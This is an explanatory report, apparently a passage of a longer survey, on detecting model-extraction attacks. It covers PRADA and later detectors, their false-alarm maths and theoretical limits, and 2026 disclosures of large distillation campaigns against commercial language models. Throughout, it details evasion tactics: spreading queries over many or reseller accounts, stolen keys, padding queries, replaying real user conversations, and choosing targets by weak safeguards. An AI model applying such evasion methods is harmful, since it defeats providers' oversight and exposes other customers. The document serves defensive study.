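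An alarm after 120 queries may come too late for an easy task. In the team's stealing experiments, the answers to the first 100 real digits were enough to make a fairly close copy. Stopping the attacker at that point would have prevented more harm if the aim was to make adversarial examples. With only the real images, the new attack could make the digit classifier give a particular wrong answer 7% of the time and the sign classifier 17% of the time. After about 100,000 queries, these rates were 39% and 85%.

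The result for the new attack on traffic signs is also less certain than the table suggests. In another version of the paper, Juuti and colleagues use a threshold of 0.94 for this attack, which they cite as an example of spacing synthetic images so that the distances look normal. False alarms on the sign classifier appeared somewhere between 0.87 and 0.90, so a threshold of 0.94 would presumably cause more.

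### The simulated customers

To simulate ordinary traffic, Juuti and colleagues created 30 artificial clients, 15 for each classifier. Each client sent 6,000 images picked at random from one source. For the digit classifier, the sources were its own standard dataset, digits collected by the US Postal Service, and random pixels. For the sign classifier, they were German signs (the kind it had learned from), Belgian signs, and random pixels. The researchers varied the sources to check that PRADA tolerates clients whose images differ from the training data, and it did.

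A further test imitated a self-driving car, which photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. The team used 207 sequences of 30 photographs each and ran the test five times, shuffling the order of the sequences. Photographs within a sequence are close together while those from different sequences are far apart, so the distances fit a bell curve less well. The thresholds for the sign classifier are lower because German signs, especially in sequences, produced lower values of $W$ than Belgian signs or random pixels did.

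To measure PRADA's false alarm rate, Juuti and colleagues divided each client's 6,000 queries into 120 blocks of 50 and counted the blocks in which PRADA raised at least one alert. A provider would care more about how many customers it wrongly accuses. If 0.6% of blocks contained a false alarm and each block were independent, about half of all clients would have at least one in 6,000 queries. The real share is probably lower, since $W$ changes slowly as the list grows and false alarms are likely to cluster in a few clients.

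The false-alarm rate of 0.0% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose the thresholds using the same artificial traffic on which it measured the rate. Even if the digit classifier's 15 clients had been a random sample of real customers, no false alarms among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. The test shows that $W$ can separate these attacks from random draws of images, but a provider would need records from real customers to know how often PRADA would wrongly flag them.

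### Memory and computing time

PRADA has to keep the queries in $G_c$, because it compares new ones with them. For clients who sent 6,000 queries, it stored between 30% and 56% of the images:

| Source of the client's images | Images stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Postal digits | 1,804 | 1.0 MB |
| Standard digits | 3,374 | 1.9 MB |
| German signs | 3,025 | 28.1 MB |
| Belgian signs | 3,254 | 30.2 MB |

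The attackers' stored queries took up less space (about 55 kB for digits and 3.2 MB for signs) because PRADA detected the attacks so early. Juuti and colleagues concluded that a server with a few hundred simultaneous clients would need a few gigabytes, which is manageable. At 30 MB each, a million clients would need 30 terabytes, even though these images are tiny. The stored set keeps growing as a client sends more queries, but at a slowing rate.

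Computing time may be the greater problem. *ES Attack* (2020), a paper on a stealing method that generates its own images, reports that PRADA took about 33 hours to process 300,000 small synthetic images, or roughly 2.5 images per second. The researchers expected it to slow down further as queries accumulated and judged it impractical for a commercial service. A provider could probably avoid part of the delay by recalculating $W$ from the whole list once every hundred queries instead of after every one. But PRADA must still compare each new input with all the stored ones, so the work grows with the client's history.

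### The conditions PRADA depends on

PRADA keeps a separate record for each client, so it works only if a client corresponds to one user. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can defeat the method by dividing the queries among them. False alarms could also occur when a whole firm shares one account, because the record mixes images from several departments, and the combined distances may have two or three peaks even though each department's traffic looks normal.

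PRADA also doesn't calculate $W$ until it has more than 100 distances for a client, so it can't protect some of the simplest models. Tramèr and colleagues needed only a few dozen queries on average to copy a two-class logistic regression. If the heart-risk model were a logistic regression, a thief could finish copying it before PRADA's first test.

The distance has to reflect a real difference between inputs. Juuti and colleagues suggest alternatives to Euclidean distance for data other than images, such as decibels for audio. Even for images, pixel distance is crude, because shifting a photograph slightly sideways can change most of its pixels without changing what it shows. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which uses a client's history to detect a related attack, criticises PRADA's reliance on this measure. For patient records, the provider would have to decide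 how many points of blood pressure count as much as being a smoker, and $W$ would depend on that choice.

Finally, PRADA relies on the distances between ordinary queries following a bell curve, and they might not for innocent reasons. A doctor might resubmit each patient's record with "smoker" changed to "non-smoker", to show patients what they would gain by quitting. Every resubmitted record would be the same distance from its original, which is the pattern PRADA is designed to flag. The artificial clients drew their images at random, so apart from the driving sequences, the experiments did not cover habits of this kind.

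### The authors' caveats and proposed responses

Juuti and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the algorithm and even the secret threshold, and who adds useless queries to make the distances look normal again. They estimated that this would take between 3 and 10 extra queries for every useful one, depending on the attack and the target. The estimate is a lower bound, because they adjusted the list of distances directly without making images that would produce those distances, and their simple attempts to make such images failed. PRADA could therefore force even an attacker who gets past it to send many more queries.

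PRADA's creators made more modest claims over time. The slides for their 2019 conference talk describe robust detection as still an open problem. The slides for *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, a later talk by N. Asokan, one of the creators, state that the alarm responds only to synthetic queries. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a different defence, likewise found only a subtle difference in $W$ between ordinary clients and attackers who use natural photographs.

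After an alarm, the provider can block the client. Juuti and colleagues think this would work well for a model that runs on a single customer's device, where the attacker can't simply open another account. They also suggest that the provider could keep answering but return the second or third most likely class. An attacker searching for the boundary between two classes may then think a query has crossed it, and the copy learns the wrong boundary. This would be risky for a medical model, because a doctor flagged by mistake may act on a wrong risk category, whereas a doctor who is blocked will notice and complain.

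### Text instead of images

PRADA needs a different way to measure distance between text queries, because sentences have no pixels to subtract. The usual solution is an encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The distances then depend on the encoder as well as on the client's queries. A chat model also returns no class labels, so the provider can't group queries by class and has to either compare each query with all the client's stored queries or invent categories for them.

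*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* tested PRADA on text, using 14 pairings of stealing queries with ordinary ones. With its original scoring rule, PRADA raised alarms for 51.6% of ordinary clients and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms did not help tell them apart. The researchers then adapted it to judge batches of 1,500 queries and to set its limits from ordinary text traffic. The adapted version wrongly flagged 7.3% of ordinary batches and caught 77.8% of batches made up entirely of stealing queries.

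Much of the improvement came from raising an alarm when the score was unusually high as well as when it was unusually low. The original rule flags only a poor fit to the bell curve. For text, stealing queries can differ from ordinary traffic in either direction, so the provider has to learn how the distances between its own customers' queries are normally distributed instead of relying on the bell curve.

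## Tests and theoretical limits of query-pattern detection

PRADA becomes less reliable as an attacker's queries look more like ordinary traffic. Its four creators and Buse Gul Atli later re-tested Knockoff Nets, the attack that uses public photographs, and built a detector for it in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. They sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to each of five image classifiers and trained copies on the scores the classifiers returned.

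Their detector is another classifier, trained to tell the target's training images from ImageNet photographs. A provider could put it in front of the interface as a filter. In the table, attack queries are new ImageNet photographs and ordinary queries are the target's test images.

| Target | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Attack queries flagged | Ordinary queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
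| Everyday objects (Caltech256) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 63% | 44% |
| Bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 93% | 7% |
| Eye disease | 71.1% | 53.5% | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 96% | 4% |

The detector failed on Caltech256 because 42% of that dataset's labels also occur in ImageNet, compared with 1% for birds and none for eye disease. A provider can't tell from a photograph of an everyday object whether it came from a customer or from the attacker's collection. Two of three existing methods for spotting unfamiliar images caught more of the attack's photographs (87% and 88%) at the same false alarm rate of 44%, but that rate is far too high for practical use. At a 5% false alarm rate, none of the three caught more than 13%. Such a filter therefore suits a specialised service much better than a general one. Even for birds, a customer who sent 100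 photographs would set it off about seven times, so a provider couldn't sensibly act on a single flagged image.

The copies were also less accurate under some conditions. When the team trained the traffic sign target from scratch instead of starting from a public network, the copy reached only 54.5% accuracy, compared with the target's 91.5%. Returning labels without scores cut the copy's accuracy from 54.8% to 18.0% on 200 bird species, but only from 92.4% to 91.6% on 43 kinds of traffic sign. This fits the earlier suggestion that scores matter more when there are many labels. The team's results also varied between versions. An earlier poster, *Stealing Complex DNN Models* by Atli, Szyller and colleagues, reported 61% for the sign copy.

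The filter depends on the attacker lacking suitable images. The team argues that someone who knows what a service does can often collect unlabelled images similar to its customers' images, and that any method that relies on detecting unfamiliar inputs would then do no better than random guessing.

### Single queries and whole histories

A detector that evaluates each query separately doesn't rely on the sender's identity, so spreading queries across several accounts makes no difference. Atli's filter works this way, and so does *FlowGuard* (2026), which protects intrusion detection systems in energy networks. FlowGuard estimates how common each input would normally be and flags the improbable ones.

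In *When Not to Classify*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2018) also start from single queries, but they examine the target network's inner layers. If an attacker slightly alters a picture of a 3 until the model labels it 8, the inner layers may still respond much as they do to a 3. The detector scores this mismatch for each image, groups the images into sets of five, and raises an alarm if any set scores too high.

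They tested it on Papernot and colleagues' attack on handwritten digits and measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack batch scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). As batches grew, averaging the scores over a whole batch levelled off at about 0.95, while the sets of five came closer to 1. But the tests covered only the attack's later rounds, and by the first of these the copy's adversarial examples already succeeded about 80% of the time, so it is unclear whether the alarm would come early enough to matter.

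Wang and colleagues also point out that images of random pixels, 5,000 of which PRADA had failed to detect, look nothing like real digits, so a detector that compares queries with normal inputs would flag them immediately.

Other detectors follow each account's history, as PRADA does, but measure something other than the spacing of queries. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes one that uses a neural network to compress each query into a short description and tracks how a user's descriptions are distributed. The paper reports that the detector separated three types of attack from ordinary use and also caught attackers who knew about it.

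### Comparing an account with the training data

Mei and colleagues combine the two approaches in D-ADD's detector. The detector compares an account's recent queries, as a group, with the target model's training data. One blurred photograph from an honest customer may look stranger than one of an attacker's images, but such differences should average out over a few dozen queries.

The comparison uses features, the numbers that the target's inner layers compute from an image. For each class $c$, the provider stores the mean $\mu_c^r$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c^r$ of the training images' features. (A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together.) For each account it keeps the features of the latest $N$ queries, sorts them by predicted class, and calculates the same statistics, $\mu_c^a$ and $\Sigma_c^a$. The squared Fréchet distance between the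 two is

$$d_c = \lVert \mu_c^r - \mu_c^a \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left[\Sigma_c^r + \Sigma_c^a - 2\left(\Sigma_c^r \Sigma_c^a\right)^{1/2}\right],$$

and the account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries $n_c$ in each class:

$$\text{score} = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\, d_c.$$

With a single feature, $d_c$ is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose an account has sent 64 images, and the model has labelled 48 of them "cat" and 16 "dog".

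| Class | Training images: mean, s.d. | Account's images: mean, s.d. | $d_c$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0, 1.0 | 2.5, 1.2 | 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Dog | 5.0, 1.0 | 7.0, 2.0 | 4.00 + 1.00 = 5.00 | 0.25 |

The score is 0.75 × 0.29 + 0.25 × 5.00, or about 1.47, and most of it comes from "dogs" that don't look much like the dogs in the training data. Because the comparison is class by class, a customer who sends only cats isn't penalised. When Mei and colleagues compared all the queries with all the training data at once, customers like this caused many more errors.

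The detector was tested on five image classifiers. The table shows the percentage of attack queries each detector missed when it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary queries. A detector that guessed at random would miss 95% of attack queries. The confidence and energy methods judge each query individually, using the target model's outputs.

| Target | Ordinary queries | Attack queries | Confidence | Energy | PRADA | Mei and colleagues |
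|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Same dataset | Clothing | 5.3 | 2.2 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Clothing | Same dataset | Digits | 90.6 | 91.8 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same dataset | CIFAR-100 | 34.5 | 35.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Same dataset | CIFAR-10 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 70.2 | 11.1 |
| Flowers | Same dataset | Indoor scenes | 51.2 | 63.5 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| Digits | Postal digits | Clothing | 56.8 | 53.1 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
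| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 49.2 | 1.1 |

The last two rows are the most informative, since real customers rarely have images from the same source as the training data. Some of the other rows are easy tests, because digits are easy to distinguish from shirts. PRADA does poorly partly because all the images are natural rather than synthetic.

Mei and colleagues' method also needs much less storage than PRADA, about 64 kB per account compared with up to 30 MB, and it adds less than five milliseconds to each query. When D-ADD gave flagged accounts random labels, the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy of the CIFAR-10 model fell from 87.1% to 10.3%, about the level of guessing, while the target model's accuracy for ordinary users didn't change.

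In a further test, the attacker mixed genuine CIFAR-10 images with foreign ones. With 5,000 genuine images in the mixture, the copy reached 25.9% accuracy against the defence. A copy trained only on the answers to those 5,000 images reached 70.8%, so adding the foreign images made the copy less accurate. But a detector that flags departures from the training data would presumably not flag the genuine images.

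Mei and colleagues accept this limit because, they argue, someone with plenty of suitable images has no need to steal the model. Atli's team would disagree, because an attacker may have images but lack the labels that the interface provides. Who is right probably depends on the service, since photographs of traffic signs are easier to collect than patients' records.

### Text traffic

PRADA did no better than chance on text until researchers adapted it. SEAT, which looks for pairs of similar queries, also barely distinguished attackers from ordinary users. In the tests for *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of ordinary users.

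The detector proposed there compares a window of 1,500 incoming queries with windows of past ordinary ones. A function $k$ measures how similar two queries are after encoding. The maximum mean discrepancy between an ordinary window $X$ and an incoming window $Y$ is then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean } k(x,x') + \text{mean } k(y,y') - 2 \times \text{mean } k(x,y).$$

The result is close to zero if queries are on average no more similar to others in their own window than to those in the other window. Within-window averages of 0.30 and 0.40 and a cross-window average of 0.20 give a result of 0.30, which would suggest the windows cover different topics.

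Across 14 pairings of attack and ordinary queries, the detector had a false alarm rate of 0.3% and caught every window made up entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7% of windows in which 10% of the queries were attacks, and 59.0% when 5% were. But it needs a lot of traffic. In a test on five of the pairings, shrinking the window to 100 queries reduced the detection rate for windows with 5% attack queries to about 1%. Attackers who chose more ordinary-looking queries were somewhat harder to detect, but ended up with worse copies of the model.

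The 0.3% is probably optimistic, because the ordinary test windows came from the same collections as the reference windows, while topics in real traffic change from week to week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 24 weeks of real conversations with ChatGPT. The thresholds were meant to give false alarms 1% of the time but gave them 11.6% of the time.

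Khilar's own detectors look for groups of accounts whose queries depart from recent traffic in the same way. After finalizing the design, Khilar tested three versions on 17 later weeks, with an attacker who spread questions from a mathematics dataset over 50 accounts. The detectors caught the attack in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that looked at one account at a time caught it in at most 1% of the earlier weeks. Campaigns that imitated ordinary users more closely were harder to catch, though in a small test those that escaped every detector gained at most 42% of the benefit of an undisguised campaign.

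These results are for a favourable case, since the attacker held at least 14% of the accounts Khilar monitored. When the share was 2.5% or less, which is more realistic for a large provider, no detector caught attacks reliably with few false alarms. One detector also flagged innocent groups running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged stealing. It was detecting several accounts moving to the same topic, which also happens when customers compare models.

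### Linking accounts

The idea of pooling evidence across clients is older than PRADA. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) describes a monitor that estimates how much of a decision tree a group of clients could have reconstructed together. In one test, after 1,000 queries from each client, the estimate was 28% for one attacker, 51% for three working together and 69% for five. *FDINet* (2023) compares clients in pairs, assuming that queries from the same attack disturb the target model's internal features in similar ways. A million clients make about 500 billion pairs, so a provider would first need some other reason to suspect particular clients.

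Pooling queries also creates a privacy risk. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that if a detector checks each query against a shared log, a client may be able to infer what other people have asked from how the detector responds.

Timing can link accounts without comparing the content of their queries. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), Khilar gives the example of eight programs sharing 40 access keys. Each program waits for an answer before sending its next query, so about eight keys are busy at any moment, although which eight keeps changing. With 40 unrelated customers, the number would vary much more. If $X_i$ is the number of queries in progress on key $i$, the ratio

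$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(X_i)}$$

is about 1 for independent customers and lower for keys that take turns. If each key is busy a fifth of the time, its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 40 variances add up to 6.4. A total that hardly moves from eight might have a variance of 0.8, which makes $R$ about 0.13.

Khilar used timing to extend a list of suspects. Given a fifth of the keys in a group, the method ranked the rest within 20 minutes with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00, both on a live test system with 742 keys and among up to 3,069 real accounts. It worked on four ways of sharing keys, but other arrangements leave little or no trace in the timing. Timing can show that accounts share software, but not what the software is for. One of the four groups, for example, was a simulated company that spread its legitimate work over ten keys.

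### False alarms among a million clients

Even an excellent detector accuses mostly innocent clients if attackers are rare enough. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 clients, of whom 100 are attackers, and a detector that catches all 100 with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. (One provider reports a rate below that for its own classifiers, according to Khilar.) The 999,900 innocent clients produce about 1,000 false alarms, so the share of attackers among flagged clients is

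$$\frac{100}{100 + 0.001 \times 999{,}900} \approx 9\%.$$

At a false alarm rate of 5%, as in Mei and colleagues' comparison, the provider would flag about 50,000 innocent clients. If it instead ran the 0.1% detector every week and each week's errors were independent, it would flag about the same number at least once in a year.

A second signal can greatly improve detection. Suppose the provider checks the 1,100 flagged clients for shared timing, and this check catches 90% of attackers. The improvement depends on how many of the wrongly flagged clients also fail the check.

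| Evidence against the client | Attackers flagged | Innocent clients flagged | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Both, if 1% of the innocent also fail the second | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Both, if 30% of the innocent also fail the second | 90 | 300 | 23% |

The middle row assumes that the two kinds of error are independent. The last row may be closer to the truth for content and timing, because a company that tests models from ten accounts can look suspicious on both. A signal whose errors have different causes, such as a stolen payment card, would be more useful.

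### When no monitor can tell the difference

Statistical tests can't distinguish attackers from innocent users who send the same pattern of queries. Khilar's paper on query monitoring quantifies this limit. Suppose that in a share $\pi$ of weeks, some innocent group sends queries with the same statistical pattern as an attack. A monitor that catches the attack with probability $\beta$ also flags that group with probability $\beta$, so it raises false alarms in at least a share $\pi\beta$ of weeks. If the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks, then $\beta \le \alpha/\pi$. With $\pi = 20\%$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, the monitor can catch at most 5% of such attacks.

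Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, proved that an attacker can sometimes learn a significant amount from queries that look innocent. Their proof uses a problem called learning parity with noise. Someone chooses a secret set of positions in a string of bits. For each of many random strings, they reveal whether the secret positions contain an odd number of 1s, but sometimes give the wrong answer. If every answer were correct, the secret could be found by solving linear equations, but nobody knows an efficient method that works despite the errors, and cryptographers commonly assume that none exists.

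Under this assumption, a learner can make useful queries look random and keep a secret key for interpreting the answers. An observer with limited computing power who sees every query and answer learns no more than they would from random inputs and their labels. Canetti and Karchmer proved this for parity functions and for decision trees whose size is polynomial in the number of inputs. For trees, the learner is only guaranteed a close approximation.

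In 2023, Karchmer studied efficient defences that judge clients only by the distribution of their queries. He proved that, for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, no such defence can both let ordinary clients use the model freely and stop anyone trying to copy it. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard even for algorithms with subexponential running time.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone can copy a particular deployed model unnoticed. In Canetti and Karchmer's construction for trees, the disguised queries look like uniformly random strings of bits, and real customers' queries seldom do. A random patient record might combine pregnancy with prostate cancer, and the hospital group could flag it for that reason alone. Karchmer extended the method to some other distributions, but only for models that depend on very few inputs, and only where the inputs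 vary independently. Real patient data don't meet the second condition, because age and blood pressure tend to rise together.

The proofs also don't cover large neural networks or language models, and they don't give a practical query budget for any commercial service. They don't apply to a provider that changes its answers or uses evidence other than the queries, such as payment records.

An attacker needs the disguise only if the model is hard to learn from random examples, since otherwise the attacker can send random inputs. Karchmer's framework also shows that a monitor provably protects a hard-to-learn model if it forces every client to send queries that look like ordinary ones and nobody can efficiently learn the model from such queries.

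## Reported copying of deployed services

The main evidence on how often outsiders copy commercial models comes from companies that sell access to large language models. Researchers' tests on BigML and Amazon can't measure this. Nearly all the companies' detailed reports date from 2026. They claim that someone sent very large numbers of suspicious queries, that a particular company was behind them, and that the answers improved that company's own model.

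### The 2026 disclosures

Google published first, in February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that private companies around the world, and some researchers, had frequently tried to copy Google's Gemini models. The group had seen no such attempts by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. It described one campaign of over 100,000 queries, which covered a wide range of tasks in languages other than English, but did not name the sender.

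Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also accused Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

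Three more disclosures came in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese companies and gives a much larger count for Alibaba. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign in July. Most of the figures for that campaign come from Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), an article on the security news site CyberScoop.

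| Source | Accused company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February | Not named | Over 100,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 24,000 for all three companies | Not stated |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | (as above) | Not stated |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | (as above) | Not stated |
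| Reuters, on Anthropic's June letter | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | May to July |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network | May to July |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Not stated | 14 days in July |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | 17 days in June and July |
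| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days in March and April |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Six companies | "Millions" | Resellers and bulk subscriptions | Since late 2024 |
| Johnson, on OpenAI's September report | Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 in two days | 4,000, later 15,000 | 1 to 28 July |

The two Alibaba rows overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If the June figure was complete, Alibaba must have sent at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports, so the two rows are compatible.

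These are counts of exchanges, and the number of training examples could be much smaller. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi model. It did this almost 300,000 times in ten days, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research software. Anthropic gives only one total per company, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 151 million exchanges provided material for a copy.

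Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all report attempts to obtain their models' hidden reasoning traces.

### Accounts that don't correspond to companies

A query limit applies to each account separately, and nearly everything the providers describe makes limiting one account a poor way to limit the company behind it.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies have to get it through someone else. Resellers, which the US agencies call "transfer stations", run large collections of accounts opened under false identities. Anthropic found one network managing more than 20,000 accounts at once. In the DeepSeek campaign, separate accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic took this to be load balancing, or spreading the work across accounts to get answers faster and attract less notice. The White House adviser Michael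 Kratsios also referred to tens of thousands of proxy accounts in an April memo, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

Some resellers also use access keys stolen from legitimate customers, according to Anthropic. The provider then records the queries under the name of a real firm that knows nothing about the copying. If the provider caps that firm's queries, the copying may use up the firm's allowance.

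According to NSA, CISA and FBI, companies also reach the same model through the provider's own interface, through cloud platforms that resell it, and through aggregators, which pass requests on to many different models and hide who sent them. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A provider that counts queries only on its own interface therefore sees only part of a campaign, as does each cloud platform.

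The network of 20,000 accounts mixed distillation queries with unrelated requests. Anthropic believes this was meant to make detection harder, but it could also be the result of a reseller serving many different customers. In September, Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The content of the queries seems to have changed as well. In February, Anthropic described hundreds of accounts sending variations on a single instruction tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow ability. Laboratory detectors that pool evidence across accounts are good at finding such patterns, at least when the attacker holds a large share of the accounts. By September, Anthropic was reporting that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had fed real conversations from their own users into Claude. Xiaomi, for instance, replayed developers' coding sessions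 with its MiMo models. People wrote those requests for their own purposes, so a detector that looks for unusual content would find little. Volume, timing and payment records could still reveal such a campaign.

Banning accounts slows a campaign only briefly. After Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, a legal and policy journal. Anthropic later banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In OpenAI's case, Johnson reports that the number of suspicious users grew from 4,000 to 15,000 in about three days.

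Finally, a company can train on a model's answers without querying the model. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Intermediaries had logged these exchanges, often without telling the users. Each user may have stayed well within any reasonable query limit, and the buyer doesn't appear in the provider's records.

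According to the same account, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's, and Anthropic concludes that its purpose is to collect exchanges for training. That may be right, but the choice of models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a reseller that only wanted to make money from customers in blocked countries would also concentrate on models they couldn't get elsewhere. The hidden ownership is more suspicious.

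### Who sent the queries

In February, Anthropic said it had attributed the campaigns using matching internet addresses, request metadata (the technical information that accompanies a query), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It also gave more specific evidence for each company. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted the company's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

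Metadata that points to named employees would be nearly conclusive evidence of identity if outsiders could examine it. Moving to a new model within a day is very weak evidence, since any keen customer might do that.

The September report gives more detail about what the companies did with Claude but less about how Anthropic identified them. Some of the detail probably comes from the companies' own staff. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and that Zhipu's employees chose targets by how weak they thought the safeguards were. When a company asks the target model for help with copying it, the company reveals some of its code and plans to the provider. These would be much better evidence of the company's identity than an internet address, which may only identify a reseller.

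OpenAI disclosed less. According to Johnson, it said that people working on Moonshot's behalf were responsible for a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all of it was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. An attacker who learns how it was detected can hide better next time, but readers are left with only the company's word. According to Just Security, OpenAI had previously told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had written code to access American models.

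Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are accused in both Anthropic's September report and the agencies' advisory. Anthropic also names Xiaomi and SenseTime, and the agencies also name StepFun. The two sets of accusations are not independent, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and part of the advisory may rest on the same logs.

Most of the public replies seem to have come from the Chinese government rather than the companies. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called the advisory's allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run *Global Times*. The spokesperson also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. The foreign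 ministry answered Anthropic's September report by rejecting what it called distortions and smears, according to the Hong Kong business channel Now財經 in *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*.

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment in July. A company might stay silent on legal advice whether or not the accusation is true, so the lack of response is weak evidence either way.

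Some of the criticism concerns whether the conduct is wrong rather than whether it happened. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology. Several AI experts replied that a model's output isn't under copyright and that the officials had not justified their claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In its February post, Anthropic based its complaint on its terms of service and regional restrictions, which a company can break without infringing copyright.

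### Whether the answers improved a rival's model

NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest version of this claim, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement" to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale is a measure of effort, and a company could have put in a lot of effort for a modest return.

Anthropic also claims that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. It says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved abilities such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This fits the published experiments. DeepSeek greatly improved smaller models with about 800,000 examples from its own R1, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times as many. That was probably enough for a large effect, but the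 actual effect depends on how many of the exchanges Alibaba kept, how good they were, and what Qwen could already do.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, tried to estimate the effect soon after Anthropic's February post, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a new model and guessed that a small team had been experimenting. He took the other two companies more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he put their combined total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset, the examples used to teach the finished base model how to respond, had 20 billion tokens, and he thought a tenfold increase would be reasonable. The two companies could therefore have improved their models meaningfully.

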